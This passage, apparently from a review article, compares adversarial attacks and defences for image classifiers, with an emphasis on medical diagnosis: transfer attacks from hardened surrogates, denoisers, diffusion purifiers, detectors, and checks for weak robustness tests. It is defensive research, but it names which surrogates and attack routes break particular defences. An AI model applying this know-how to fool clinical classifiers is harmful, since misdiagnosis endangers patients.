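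Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) report average clean accuracies for 163 victim models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. On CIFAR-10, hardened networks averaged 87.7% and undefended ones 94.0%. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. The two groups also differ in architecture, so hardening may not account for the whole gap.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues developed two variants of adversarial training for medical images. One trains on multiple perturbations, and the other accounts for which images the network misclassifies. They compared both with standard adversarial training and reported significantly better robustness for their diagnostic networks, which covered melanoma, diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays.

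### Attacks from undefended and hardened surrogates

Attacks computed on an undefended surrogate transfer poorly to a hardened victim. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, posted in July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked ImageNet-style photographs using PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels. They used 500 images that all the compared networks had classified correctly.

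| Surrogate | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | Same network (direct attack) | 100% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Hardened ResNet-50 | Same network (direct attack) | 32.2% |
| Hardened ResNet-50 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 5.6% |
| Four hardened networks | One another | 1.4% to 13.6% |

Sharing an architecture hardly helped transfer when only one of the two networks had a defence. The texture example suggests that this is because an undefended surrogate's gradient mostly follows faint patterns that the hardened victim has learned not to use, whereas two hardened networks both have to rely on the more robust patterns that remain. Consistent with this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that maps of sensitive pixels were similar for hardened networks and almost unrelated for other pairs.

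Transfer between the four hardened networks averaged 5.8%, about a fifth of the 30.2% average for direct attacks. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore overstates how well attacks transfer between these classifiers.

Fenaux and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine attacks on 78 CIFAR-10 victims and 85 ImageNet victims. The budgets were 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The table gives the victims' average error rate under the most damaging attack for each kind of surrogate:

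| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3% | 16.9% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 71.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3% | 32.0% | 36.5% |

The best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points of error on the hardened CIFAR-10 victims, compared with 17.2 for the best attack from a hardened surrogate. Tests that use only undefended surrogates can thus understate the added error almost fourfold. Hardening still helped a great deal, since undefended victims misclassified nearly every attacked image.

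The 95.5% in the first row comes from LGV, an attack that first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate. Without LGV, no hardened surrogate caused more than 33% error on undefended CIFAR-10 victims. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the retraining weakens the surrogate's defence.

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether attacks made on a more robust surrogate transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten as surrogates. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its attacks' success on the other models lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness matters little. With only ten surrogates, though, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in seven, so the experiment rules out a strong relationship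 but not a moderate one.

At a larger budget of 16 grey levels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD on a hardened Swin-B fooled undefended networks on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for PGD on an undefended ResNet-50. They warn that success at this budget may reflect general damage to the image. A control with shuffled perturbations, like the one Bortsova and colleagues ran on scans, would help to test this.

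### Cleaning the image first

A denoiser cleans a possibly attacked image before the classifier processes it. This is useful to a hospital because the classifier stays unchanged. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (Kansal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) tested a denoiser on chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. The surrogate was a VGG-19 pre-trained on ImageNet, and the victim was COVID-Net, which has a different architecture and was trained on the same image collection. For each image, ε was drawn at random between 0.8 and 8, presumably in grey levels.

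Without a denoiser, direct attacks reduced the VGG-19's accuracy from 91% to 8%. The same adversarial images reduced COVID-Net's accuracy from 87% to 64% with FGSM and to 67% with PGD. Among images that each model classified correctly before the attack, FGSM succeeded on about 91% directly and 26% by transfer.

The denoiser, a network called DUNET, learns to predict a correction that cancels the perturbation. Kansal and colleagues trained it in three ways. The pixel loss compares the cleaned image with the original, pixel by pixel. The logit loss compares the VGG-19's logits for the two images, and the third version adds the two losses. The table gives accuracy on attacked images:

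| Denoiser | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 64% |
| Pixel loss | 8% | 64% |
| Logit loss | 82% | 33% |
| Both losses | 76% | 38% |

Training the denoiser with the pixel loss did not help because the perturbation is already tiny when measured in pixels, which leaves little to reduce. The logit loss measures the perturbation's effect after the layers have amplified it, and training with this loss protected the VGG-19. But the resulting denoiser was tuned to the VGG-19, and its output images degraded COVID-Net's performance more than the attack did.

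Kansal and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine a class's precision and recall. After cleaning with the logit-loss denoiser, COVID-Net scored 0.00 for COVID-19, 0.50 for normal and 0.00 for pneumonia. If the three classes were equally common, a network that called every film normal would get these scores and the observed accuracy of 33%. The attack alone had only partly succeeded, but with the defence added, COVID-Net apparently missed the diagnosis in every patient with disease.

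Even the 82% calls for caution, because the attacker computed the perturbations on the VGG-19 alone, without the denoiser. Kansal and colleagues also don't report how cleaning affects accuracy on unattacked images.

### Purifiers with a common weakness

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to the image to mask the perturbation and then remove the noise step by step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. On clean photographs, the eight purifiers reduced accuracy by between 2 and 13 percentage points.

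Ordinary PGD, computed on the classifier without a purifier, succeeded on 5% to 33% of images. The researchers then computed the attack through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method with only three denoising steps, and averaged the gradient over five random runs. This attack succeeded on 58% to 96% of images when transferred to the other eight purifiers. The reported average of 80.4% includes a classifier with no purifier; excluding it lowers the average to 79.5%.

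The attack's success depended on the surrogate purifier. Against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images when computed through the fast diffusion method and 7.4% when computed through a simple averaging filter. Perturbations that survive a strong purifier tend to survive a weak one, but not vice versa.

All these systems used the same undefended ResNet-50 behind the purifier, and the attacker had the ResNet-50's weights. The results therefore apply to a public classifier behind an unknown purifier. Transfer would probably be weaker with a private classifier.

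The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also hides the classifier from the attacker. It generates the attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 grey levels. The defences tested include an adversarially trained network, HGD (the kind of denoiser Kansal and colleagues adapted), randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer), and the purifiers NRP and DiffPure.

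| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Variance tuning | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

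OPS randomly varies the image and the perturbation while computing gradients, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. HGD appears to be the best defence against plain iterative attacks but the worst against OPS, so ranking defences by their performance against one weak attack is unreliable.

Most of plain iteration's 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained network probably consists of errors the network makes on clean images, so the figure understates how well the defence works. The benchmark gives no clean error rate, but this is likely because many attacks of very different strength score close to 40% on the network. With 39.7% as the baseline error rate, OPS fooled the network on about 35% of the images it would otherwise have got right, and DRA on about 52%. The perturbation budget is also four times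 the one that RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, uses for ImageNet.

The targeted results support this reading, because an ordinary error rarely produces the attacker's chosen class. On the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. OPS succeeded on 45.2%, a higher rate than on any undefended victim other than the surrogate. This result is odd and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

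### Detecting attacked images

A detector leaves the image alone and decides whether the classifier's answer can be trusted. Ma and colleagues built several for their retinal, chest X-ray and skin networks. One of them measures how close an image's internal features h(x) lie to those of training images from the same class:

density(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image falls with distance. An attacked image should land in a sparse region and get a low density. A simple classifier then learns where to draw the line between clean and attacked images.

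In early tests, the density detector had an AUC above 0.99 for all four attacks on all three kinds of image, and a detector trained directly on the features stayed above 0.98. A third method, based on nearest-neighbour distances, was less reliable and fell to 0.65 for FGSM on skin images. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to the simple features that medical networks learn, which make any distortion stand out.

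The detector studies computed every attack on the classifier alone, so the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Similarly high detection scores did not hold against attackers who accounted for the detector. A neural-network detector also has gradients, so an attacker can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Transferred attacks pose a separate problem, because the detectors were trained on direct attacks. In the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, transferred attacks left the victim model's average confidence close to normal, so they may also leave less distinctive features.

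Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it flags 99% of attacked scans and 1% of clean ones, and one scan in 10,000 has been attacked. Among a million scans, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 clean scans, so about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

### When a transfer attack beats a direct one

A direct attacker, who has the victim's weights, can also run any transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a surrogate. The strongest direct attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the strongest transfer attack on the same victim, images and budget. If the transfer attack succeeds more often in a test, the direct attack tested was too weak, often because the defence hides the gradient without removing the vulnerability.

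Suppose a defence rounds every pixel down to a multiple of 16 grey levels before the network reads the image. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears after rounding, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction in which to update the image, and the network would appear robust in the test. An attacker could instead compute a perturbation of 4 grey levels on a surrogate without rounding. When the defence rounds the perturbed image, about a quarter of the pixels move to the next multiple of 16, a change of 16 levels each. The average change is still 4 levels, so rounding hides the gradient without changing the average size of the perturbation.

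In the purifier results, ordinary PGD succeeded on 6.0% of images against DiffPure, but an attack transferred from another purifier succeeded on 63.6%. A developer who ran only ordinary PGD would have greatly overestimated the defence.

Several checks expose a faulty test:

- **Change the loss.** If the margin loss finds many more errors than cross-entropy, as it did on one of the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the first result was misleading.
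- **Take more steps and use more random starts.** The result is trustworthy only once further steps barely change it. PGD should also do at least as well as FGSM.
- **Run a gradient-free attack.** If Square Attack finds errors that PGD missed, the gradients are unreliable.
- **Attack the whole system.** The gradient should pass through every cleaning step, averaged over several runs if the step is random. For a step without a usable gradient, the tester needs a realistic approximation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that treating the purifier as if it changed nothing worked against simple filters (78% and 82% success) but poorly against DiffPure (16%).
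- **Raise the budget.** With ε equal to half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image then can't exceed 50% accuracy on two equally common classes. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is failing.
- **Transfer attacks from several surrogates,** including hardened ones, and compare them with the direct result.

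A defence that passes all of these checks may still fail against a better attack. AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, automates some of the checks, but a tester still has to make sure it attacks the cleaning step as well as the classifier.

### Hospitals that use public hardened models

If a hospital uses a hardened network that anyone can download, an attacker can use the same network as a surrogate. The nearest evidence comes from vision-language models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared three hardened versions of CLIP, a public image encoder, with the same language model attached to each. Direct attacks on two of them, FARE and SimCLIP, changed 13.8% and 12.8% of correct answers. Attacks transferred between these two changed 11.8% and 11.6%, while attacks from the original, undefended CLIP changed none. The hardened versions share both their starting weights and the aim of resisting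 attacks, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. However, if a hospital and an attacker fine-tuned the same public model in the same way, their models would also share both.

Such a hospital should include the public original, and other models fine-tuned from it, among its test surrogates. It should test again after fine-tuning, because ordinary training on scans may weaken the defence, as LGV's retraining seems to do in surrogates. It should also retest a denoiser whenever a vendor updates the classifier behind it, given what happened when Kansal and colleagues moved theirs from one network to another.

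Keeping a model's defence secret offers little protection. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what an attacker gains by knowing whether a model is hardened. This knowledge raised the attacked models' error in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by at most 1.04 percentage points.

These recommendations come from tests on everyday photographs by Fenaux and colleagues, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and the February benchmark, so we don't yet know how well attacks transfer between hardened diagnostic networks. The studies also don't show which diagnoses would become less accurate after hardening. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, which include some early signs of disease. A diffusion purifier redraws parts of the image and might remove a small nodule or add a false one. Testing either defence on scans would require measuring accuracy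 for each disease on clean images and running attacks from hardened surrogates with perturbations too small for a radiologist to notice.
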